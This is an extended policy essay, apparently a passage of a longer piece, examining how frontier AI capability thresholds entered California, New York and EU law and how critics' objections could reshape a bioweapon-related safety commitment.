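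The METR study illustrates their point about access. According to Mowshowitz, people who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump at Mythos, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration became visible when METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to confirm or dismiss the danger.

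Their argument strongly supports requiring companies to test, disclose and admit outside evaluators, because those rules generate the missing evidence. It doesn't show that a government should ban a model while the evidence is missing. If secrecy alone justified a ban, a company could trigger one against its whole industry by refusing to publish. The evidence-first academics had accepted part of this by 2025, when they wrote that policy should help to generate evidence.

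*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li co-led the report, and Bommasani helped to write it. It accepts as evidence not only observed harm but also modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases. As the report notes, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage.

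It matters that Li and Bommasani put their names to this, because both had signed the academics' statement that asked for a high standard of proof. A person can hold that standard without requiring deaths first. Casado's complaint that the debate consists of hypotheticals is harder to defend once simulations and controlled trials count as evidence.

But the nuclear comparison makes AI modelling look better supported than it is. Physicists could predict the damage because they understood the reaction and had tested parts of the theory in the laboratory. For biological misuse, researchers have trials of some of the steps, and for cyberattacks they have simulated networks and some real break-ins. For a runaway loop of AI research, they have about a year of benchmark scores and forecasts that Anthropic won't publish. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena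 the company, which would give legislators the evidence without restricting anyone's model.

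## Checking who chose the risks and what was left out

In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Two years earlier such frameworks were voluntary and very new. If the companies' choice of dangers was also written into law, the entrenchment charge has some basis. Anyone can check this by comparing the companies' lists with the wording of the laws.

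### How the lists reached the statute book

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed company policies built around capability thresholds in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that month. Karnofsky was then helping to develop the idea. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The governments hosting the summit left the choice of thresholds to the companies.

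The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in 2025. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, according to a statement from the code's chairs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Companies that sign commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework", according to the text of the code on the same site.

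California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the law's findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wrote that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice". They wanted to make the practice compulsory because not every developer reported enough. They also credited the California report that Fei-Fei Li co-led, so at least one of the evidence-first academics influenced the law too.

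New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill as drafted lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York had thus adopted California's definition of catastrophe within six months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical.

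Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that members had put forward by 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

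### What the laws count as a catastrophe

| Law | What counts | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Providers of the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
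| California SB 53 | A "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | The same size limits, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York, with an exemption for university research |

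Under both American laws, the incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

These categories resemble the companies' own, but the cyber category is narrower. The Binance theft of October 2026, which The Record put at about $6.3 billion, was more than six times the $1 billion limit. But people ran it, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if they had used a frontier model at every step. A company's cyber threshold would cover a model that helped people carry out such a theft.

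Both laws also exclude information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is the marginal-risk test that the evidence-first critics ask for, at least where the danger comes from information. The exclusion wouldn't cover a model that coaches someone through laboratory work, because the coaching isn't information that was already public.

The EU's list differs more. The code requires providers to always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The drafters kept harmful manipulation although OpenAI had dropped a similar category, persuasion, from its framework a few months earlier. None of the three laws has a separate category for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI and Anthropic both track, so although lawmakers borrowed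 from the companies, they didn't simply copy them.

SB 53 and the EU code both leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and the safeguards that go with them, but it doesn't set those thresholds or a limit on risk. CSET explains that under the EU code, providers also determine for themselves whether a risk is acceptable.

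California's process for updating its law is also lopsided. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list omits "catastrophic risk", so the state will regularly review who the law covers but not which dangers count. Under New York's version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, an oversight office can recommend updates to any part of the law from 2028. California's omission is some of the best evidence for the entrenchment charge, although the state's legislators can still amend the definition whenever they like.

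### The harms outside the definitions

Suppose an automated system wrongly denies a million people $2,000 each in benefits. The losses total $2 billion, twice the limit in the American laws. But they build up over many separate decisions, and the system hasn't built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control, so they wouldn't count as a catastrophe under either law. The same goes for a hiring system that discriminates, a police force that watches a whole city, or an occupation that disappears.

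In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list harms of this kind, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, concentration of power, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these become "far more important than the catastrophic ones", because they come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. They point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh factories and crowded cities although the machines stayed under their owners' control. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential but are still extremely serious.

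The claim is conditional, and it doesn't show that leaving these harms out of capability thresholds was a mistake. A threshold requires a level of ability at which the danger begins, and discrimination has no such level. A crude model or a spreadsheet that sorts job applications badly can discriminate today. A careful author with no stake in the industry would probably also have left discrimination out and asked for a different kind of rule.

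Other rules address at least some of these harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as unusual because most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. ZwillGen (2025) mentions state proposals on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The EU's definition includes fundamental rights, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example of what providers should look for. But a provider must always assess the four named risks, while it assesses others only if it identifies them as risks of its own model.

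A capability threshold can make concentration of power worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can have powerful models reduces competition and leaves only researchers at a few companies with the deep access that safety research needs. Someone who cares mainly about discrimination can consider a bioweapons threshold irrelevant, but someone more concerned about concentrated power may have to oppose it if its safeguard restricts access to the model.

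### Capture for profit

Critics who complain about who chose the risks make at least three different charges. The most familiar is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Casado worries that overreaching AI policy could enable it. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026. Neither Casado nor Sacks was talking about capability thresholds in particular. Amodei's plan went well beyond SB 53 and would let the government block risky training.

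*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how capture could happen without a conspiracy. Lawmakers in a hurry to deal with a new technology know they don't understand it, so they ask the people who do. Those people mostly work for the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't fit well with the textbook case in which established companies want strict rules to keep out new rivals. Large developers bear most of the duties, and in New York they also pay the running costs of the office that oversees them. A start-up with $400 million in revenue can train a model above the size threshold and still be exempt from most of the law.

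The laws could favour the largest companies over those just above the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 1.7% of revenue for a company with $600 million and about 0.02% for one with $60 billion. Publishing a framework and some test summaries probably costs far less. This objection applies more strongly to an approval system like the one in the MONITOR Act, because a rich company can survive a long wait for permission more easily than a poor one.

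Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as industry influence causing a policy that goes against the public interest. This makes capture harder to allege, because a company can write the first draft of a rule without capturing policy if the rule is good.

The researchers interviewed 17 sets of experts in January and February 2024, each for 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

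Experts named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers think about, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and ordinary lobbying in 13. One expert said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation", which directly supports the entrenchment charge. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that their competitors have to catch up while they spend nothing more themselves. SB 53 looks a lot like that, given its findings about industry best practice. Whether it harms the public depends on how good the existing practice is.

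The interviews give much less support to the textbook version. Most of the experts who discussed harmful outcomes feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three mentioned the use of regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One argued that talk of regulatory barriers doesn't make sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought companies weren't yet seeking protection because they hadn't made their products profitable. That view was reasonable in early 2024 but is a poor guide to late 2026. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy was captured at the time.

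Seventeen interviews can show which worries experts have, but not how often capture happens. The interviewer's table may also have prompted some of the answers. A larger study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), points the same way. They looked for signs of corporate influence in news coverage of AI, checking articles about large global AI events against 27 established patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They found 249 instances, according to the abstract on a Social Science Research Council site. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

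Those are arguments against rules. News articles are a selective source, and a company that quietly shaped a rule in its favour might never appear in one. Still, if Birhane and colleagues are right, the more common form of capture favours Casado's position.

Wei and colleagues' experts mostly feared weaker rules, and the record on SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits that fear better than it fits the textbook case. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53, written shortly before the bill passed and published by California Compute (2025), lists two industry groups that opposed it, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three more that opposed it unless amended. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In New York, the final law omitted the third-party audits of earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes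 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These changes alone don't prove that industry caused them.

Not everyone who dislikes central regulation believes that AI companies seek it to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that special interests could capture an AI regulator, but it notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expresses at least as much concern about schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies that want protection from AI.

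### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

The second charge, which doesn't depend on companies being greedy, is that people have limited attention and talk of catastrophe uses it up. *Nature* made a well-known version of it in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as urging everyone to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) extends the charge to law. He argues that governments write templates for hypothetical future systems while warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance rely on increasingly inadequate protections. His examples are an American executive order whose firmest duties applied to very large models, and the British taskforce that became AISI.

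Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge with three online experiments on 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

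As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study, whereas they would have fallen if fear of catastrophe crowded out other worries. People in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

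One result did go the other way. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points. Reading about existential risk may distract people slightly from immediate harms, but the effect would have to be much larger to support what critics claim.

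This is good evidence about newspaper readers but weak evidence about legislatures, because a participant can rate every danger at 8 out of 10, while a committee with six weeks left in its session can't pass every bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

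Research output is slightly better evidence of what institutions do. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords about risks that appear once people use AI, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, persuasion, false answers and copyright.

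Only 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those not about safety, dealt with those topics. The universities' share was 6%. After adjusting for how many authors each institution contributed, Strauss and colleagues count 67 company papers out of 1,527 and 217 university papers out of 3,578. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 25 more papers on those topics in just over five years.

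The universities didn't write the capability thresholds and don't sell chatbots, yet they neglected these topics nearly as much, so most of the gap must have another cause. Outsiders have very little data on how people use deployed AI, as Strauss and colleagues complain, and this would hold back university researchers most.

Their evidence is stronger on bias. They report that only academics now pay attention to research on ethics and bias, while company research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. They blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology (a preoccupation with existential risk). The count can't separate the two causes, because a company that fears lawsuits would also avoid publishing research on its own product's faults. They left out the system cards in which companies report test results for each model, and they couldn't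 count unpublished company research. Their keywords also don't cover job losses or surveillance, two of the harms that critics mention most.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a legislature becomes less likely to pass a law about discrimination after passing one about catastrophes, which is the most important question here. The state laws described by Fisher Phillips suggest that legislatures can pass both.

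### Replacing older safety methods

The third charge comes from people who want tougher standards. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute wrote *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the paper that accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism". They consider current models too unreliable and too easy to attack for many proposed military uses. Their main subject is military AI, but they also criticise the companies' frameworks directly, so their argument already covers capability thresholds.

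They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate how large a risk is and society should decide how much risk to accept. He thought a democracy should keep technologists out of that decision. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life.

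Once society has set a limit, engineers can design to it. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. The strictest of the four levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses, while the companies' thresholds include no comparable limit.

Khlaaf and West also object to how companies use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a limit already set for one particular use. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the limit itself, so the argument helps determine the standard it is supposed to meet. They also argue that testing a model's safety in general makes no sense. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a good result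 on a set of biology questions is no evidence that a model is reliable enough to help choose military targets.

A defender of thresholds can reply that they deal with a different problem. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but a terrorist looks for whatever the tests missed, so a failure rate measured in the laboratory won't apply to deliberate attacks. Khlaaf and West answer that people have always been able to misuse technology, and they agree that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations. They object to a government accepting capability tests in place of the old standards, which they say the US Department of Defense's Task Force Lima did when it assessed AI models for military use.

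The text of the laws supports the central point of this charge, though no survey can settle it. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that fully follows a lax framework has complied. A strict, precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, and the state lets the company choose which to make. Starr warned against this arrangement, and it's a problem whether or not the listed risks are speculative.

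This charge supports the opposite policy from Casado's. If companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public, the natural remedy is for legislators or a regulator to set the acceptable level of risk, which means a stronger law. Casado wants governments to hold off on new rules. Opponents of thresholds sometimes cite both complaints, but a legislature can't act on both.

### Interests on both sides

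Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a reason to favour commitments that Anthropic would accept. He disclosed the marriage, so readers can discount what he says accordingly. The evidence-first academics did worse on disclosure. Casper and colleagues name five signatories whose industry ties the 2024 statement left out. They include a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of Databricks, Together.ai, Anyscale, World Labs and :probabl, and new rules might affect any of these companies. In October 2024 the signatories added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't say which.

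Casado cites that same statement as proof that others share his view, and calls the people behind it "highly respected". His firm, a16z, makes its money by investing in technology companies. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture, including a16z's. One of their experts recalled the firm's 2023 promise to fund candidates who oppose what it considers misguided regulation, and said that many elected officials took it as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. Strauss and colleagues also have a possible interest, because one of them is Tim O'Reilly of the publisher O'Reilly Media and they include copyright among the risks they consider neglected. They list his affiliation openly.

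A person with an interest in a claim can still be right. A company that sells sprinklers has a reason to exaggerate the danger of fire, but fire is still dangerous. The interest matters more when readers have to take the claim on trust. Karnofsky's case for a bioweapons threshold is public and set out step by step, so even a hostile biologist can check it and identify any steps that fail. Readers can also assess the academics' advice to study marginal risk for themselves, and it is good advice regardless of who gives it.

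Anthropic's unpublished threat models are more concerning. On the other side, how much evidence a government should demand before restricting a product is a matter of judgement, and someone who sells the product will tend to ask for more.

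## Rewriting a commitment to meet the objection

The academics who want AI policy to wait for strong evidence have already asked for something close to an if-then commitment. The "blueprint" that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 would match policy responses to specific demonstrated harms as well as to model capabilities. They also make a version of the neutrality claim, arguing that even if people disagree about how much AI raises the chance of a large cyberattack, they could still make progress on how to respond. And they want warnings early enough to stop anyone from crossing "predefined red lines".

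The newsletter Transformer noted the resemblance to Karnofsky's proposal at the time and called the approach "worldview-agnostic". The dispute with these critics, at least, is over which conditions should count and what should follow from them.

The academics left the blueprint itself for later. It was the last of four milestones, after a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, and a list of possible policies. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and think existing work may already meet them. A draft entry would be easier to argue about, and the novice-weapon commitment in Karnofsky's primer is a good place to start. With his suggested figure filled in, it amounts to this:

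> If a model's advice could give a malicious novice a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

An evidence-first critic could complain that this restriction starts before anyone has shown harm, counts help that people could get elsewhere, and has no end date.

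### Waiting for a demonstrated harm

The most direct way to answer the complaint about evidence is to add a condition:

> The safeguards apply only if the model has this ability and someone has already caused serious harm with a model's help.

Nobody could then call the harm hypothetical. This rule would work well for fraud, which Karnofsky leaves out of his list of thresholds because banks can respond to early incidents. Suppose AI would enable 1,000 frauds of $1 million each. If banks and regulators act after the first ten, they will have confirmed that the danger is real after losses of only $10 million out of a possible $1 billion.

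The rule fails when the first incident does most of the damage. Karnofsky cites estimates that COVID-19 killed 7 to 13 million people and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If an engineered pandemic caused similar damage, the rule would impose the safeguards after the event they were supposed to prevent. Transformer objects to waiting because, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of such a catastrophe. The rule is even worse for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

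A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5% of the time.

The condition does more good as an alternative trigger, with "or" in place of "and":

> The safeguards apply if the model has this ability, or if investigators find that a model gave significant help in a real attempt, including a failed one.

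A foiled plot could reveal a danger that the tests missed before anyone dies. But investigators have to discover that the plotters used a model, which may be hard if the plotters ran an open-weight model on their own computer and no company has a record of the conversation. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people know strikingly little about how attackers use AI, and that incident databases rely on news reports. A lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is absent. The commitment has to keep its capability trigger and include the demand for evidence in another part.

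### Counting only what the model adds

Karnofsky's 10% is a total, so a model could cross it by adding very little. The critics' marginal risk method suggests a different wording:

> The safeguards apply if the model would raise a novice's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points over what the novice could achieve without it.

Karnofsky should have no objection in principle to the new wording, since his later paper on tripwires asks for a risk "beyond the risks that society faces by default". The wording excludes a model that only repeats what is on the internet, and it requires researchers to run a comparison instead of grading the model alone.

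The phrase "without it" is hard to define once rivals have released similar models. Suppose a novice with only the internet has a 2% chance of success, and five companies release models in turn, each adding 4 percentage points, so the chance rises to 22%. If each company compares its model with the best one already available, none reaches the 10-point threshold, although AI as a whole has added 20 points. If they all compare their models with the internet alone, the third model and every later one cross the threshold, including a sixth that adds nothing.

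Companies have tried both moving and fixed baselines. An early version of Anthropic's policy, which Karnofsky quotes, measured risk against "today's baseline" of search engines and textbooks, while OpenAI now uses the tools of 2021. A moving baseline lets the danger increase gradually, but a fixed one can restrict a model for no benefit.

A moving baseline also creates a circular excuse. If three companies have equally dangerous models behind good safeguards, each could say that its own model adds nothing because the other two exist. The baseline should therefore include only help that a determined attacker can get. A rival's model counts if it is open-weight or easy to jailbreak, but not if its safeguards work.

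With that correction, the marginal test is a sensible way to decide whether to restrict one company's model, but it doesn't address the gradual rise. A government can track the total increase since before modern AI to decide when society needs stronger defences, because by then restricting the latest model may be pointless.

The marginal test still has the unpleasant consequence that if a careless company publishes a dangerous model, every careful company's duty to restrict similar models disappears. Karnofsky openly accepts something similar, suggesting that voluntary commitments include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rival is close to building something more capable. The marginal test works like an automatic escape clause, so it should release a company only from restrictions that have stopped working and leave its duties to test and report in place.

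### A date on which the restriction ends

A precautionary safeguard can become permanent because nobody ever gathers the evidence that would remove it. An expiry date puts pressure on the people who want to keep it:

> The safeguards lapse after twelve months unless new evidence shows that they are still needed.

The developer can now act before it has proof, but only for a limited time. This time limit is a better place to require evidence than the harm trigger, because the evidence can come from a controlled trial while the safeguards are on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some support by recommending that policymakers have ways to update threshold values and replace the measures behind them, although that is milder than an automatic end date.

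If safeguards expire when no evidence of danger has emerged, developers have a reason not to look for it or report it. They control most of the evidence, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible fault can later hurt them in court. The safeguards should therefore lapse only if the developer has paid for an adequate trial and let outsiders run it.

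The commitment needs to define an "adequate" trial numerically. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices would have missed a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time, so a trial of that size could easily lead a developer to end the safeguards by mistake. To reliably detect a rise of 10 percentage points from that trial's 6.6% success rate, researchers would need about 180 people in each group instead of 77. A frontier developer can afford a trial that large.

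Frequent releases are harder to deal with. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. If every new model starts a new twelve-month period, at this pace the safeguards never expire. If one period covers the whole commitment, the result of a trial on an old model may determine the safeguards for a much stronger one. A single period is better if the trial uses the strongest model available when it begins, and if a large jump in later test scores can reopen the question. People would still disagree about what counts as a large jump.

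An expiry date is also much safer on a commitment to keep a filter than on a commitment to withhold weights. If new evidence shows that lifting a filter was a mistake, the company can restore it the same day, but it can't take back weights it has published.

### The case against nonproliferation

These changes all affect the "if" half of the commitment, and they might satisfy a critic who wants evidence first. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to the "then" half where it is meant to keep a capability scarce, which is what they mean by nonproliferation.

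Kapoor and Narayanan begin by arguing that licensing would be hard to enforce. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, keeping a capability scarce for longer than that would require controls on those models and on ordinary paid access too.

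Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens when the barrier fails. A thief might leak the weights, a training method might stop working, or somebody might find a much cheaper way to build the same model. A society that has relied on scarcity will then have few other defences. Restriction also leaves fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one model affects everyone who builds on it. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

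Their strangest argument is that nonproliferation can produce the kind of AI that its supporters fear. A model can't tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist by a single question, so a developer may want to give it the user's search history or other private data. If developers keep giving models more access and more authority to make safety decisions, those models become more powerful. This is a fair warning about where filters could lead, but a filter that uses only the conversation doesn't make the model more powerful in this way.

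Karnofsky's commitment is only partly nonproliferation in this sense. A company would want to guard its weights against theft anyway. Filtering weapons advice gives the developer control, which Narayanan and Kapoor generally dislike, but they accept that safety training hinders casual attackers. The serious conflict is over open weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't ensure that users don't get weapons advice, so for that developer the commitment amounts to a ban on publishing them.

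### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which they sort into four groups:

| Group | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Groundwork for defences and policy | Research on risks, transparency rules, more technical experts in government | Still helps |
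| Defences useful in any future | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, help for defenders to adopt AI | Still helps |
| Defences suited to normal technology | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make the AI harder to control |

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on them. They admit that the last group could backfire, and advise pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect.

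That advice works for competition policy, since a government can merge two regulators or change the rules of a market, but it doesn't work for open releases. By the time anyone sees a reason to change course, the weights will be on thousands of computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong, seems to count against releasing the weights of a model that may be over a catastrophic threshold.

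Some fairly concrete measures against biological weapons would help even if a terrorist had never used a chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and using AI to judge how risky new compounds are. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences.

Karnofsky concedes that restrictions on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice, but he thinks it may still be prudent to prepare for AI in "the world as it is", where those restrictions are incomplete. The two sides could therefore agree that the developer can relax its filter once independent testers find that screening reliably stops people who have a model's help.

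### Buying time for defenders

The best reply to the case against nonproliferation is that a delay of even a few months can be worth having. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to use such a delay by giving defenders a powerful model first. In the latest statement of their position, Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* builds a strategy around this delay. She thinks making the most of "adaptation buffers" is more realistic than nonproliferation and less authoritarian. In an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, she describes these buffers as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Society needs that time to build resilience.

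In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view by starting from the limits of controls on AI. They observe that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want societal adaptation to complement such controls.

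Whether a buffer is useful depends on how quickly governments can act. Suppose open-weight models catch up six months after a capability first appears, and legislators begin work on DNA screening only when it appears. Transformer, discussing AI legislation, imagines a delay of 24 months. With that delay, attackers would have the capability for 18 months before screening started. If the legislature had already passed the law and set aside the money, six months might be enough to put it into practice.

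Some measures shouldn't wait for a threshold. Karnofsky argues that if quick, cheap measures can remove a risk, people should take them as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible. Basic screening arguably qualifies, and Narayanan and Kapoor want it regardless of AI. The threshold should trigger only measures that are too expensive to run all the time, such as emergency laboratory inspections or extra staff to review suspicious orders.

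The other reply is that resilience is a good alternative in theory, but governments haven't funded it. Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede this, and answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but it does little to protect people whose governments don't follow it.

This is also a problem for the rewritten commitment, because a company that promises to filter its model can't promise that a government will screen DNA. If the restriction expires after a year and nobody has built the defences, the commitment will have done little more than delay the danger. Extending the filter whenever the government fails to act would avoid that, but it would also let governments keep a temporary restriction in place by doing nothing. A compromise is to allow one extension, with a public explanation from the officials who missed the deadline.

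### Rules that apply below every threshold

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while a process rule limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

Poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, since the rule may block something harmless, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce better evidence. Most of Karnofsky's "then" half is substantive. The testing needed to apply his "if" half is a process requirement, and a legislature could impose it on every frontier developer without agreeing on any particular catastrophe.

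Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals. None depends on a finding that a model is dangerous, so in principle all of them could apply below any capability threshold. They differ in how much they would help with the novice-weapon commitment:

- Model registration, basic information about each model, records of computing power, internal risk assessments and independent assessments would show which models exist and what they can do.
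- Monitoring after release, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help investigators to learn about real attempts.
- Documents on security, shutdown procedures and plans to reduce risk would show whether a developer could impose the safeguards in time.
- Public access to documents, with sensitive parts removed, and a power for courts to compare one developer's practices with another's would discourage empty paperwork.
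- A government AI institute could check the tests. Labels on AI-generated content may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would do almost nothing here.

The duties would still need some limit on who has to comply, or a student project would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power or cost to set this limit, although other critics call such measures crude. If the limit wrongly includes a company, that company has to do some unnecessary paperwork, which is much less serious than having its product wrongly banned.

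One expected complaint is that 15 duties are too many, and the reply is that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome ones. That reply is convincing for OpenAI but less so for a company just above the size limit. An independent assessment can also become a substantive restriction in practice if the developer has to wait months for it before releasing anything. A fixed deadline for the assessor would prevent most of that delay.

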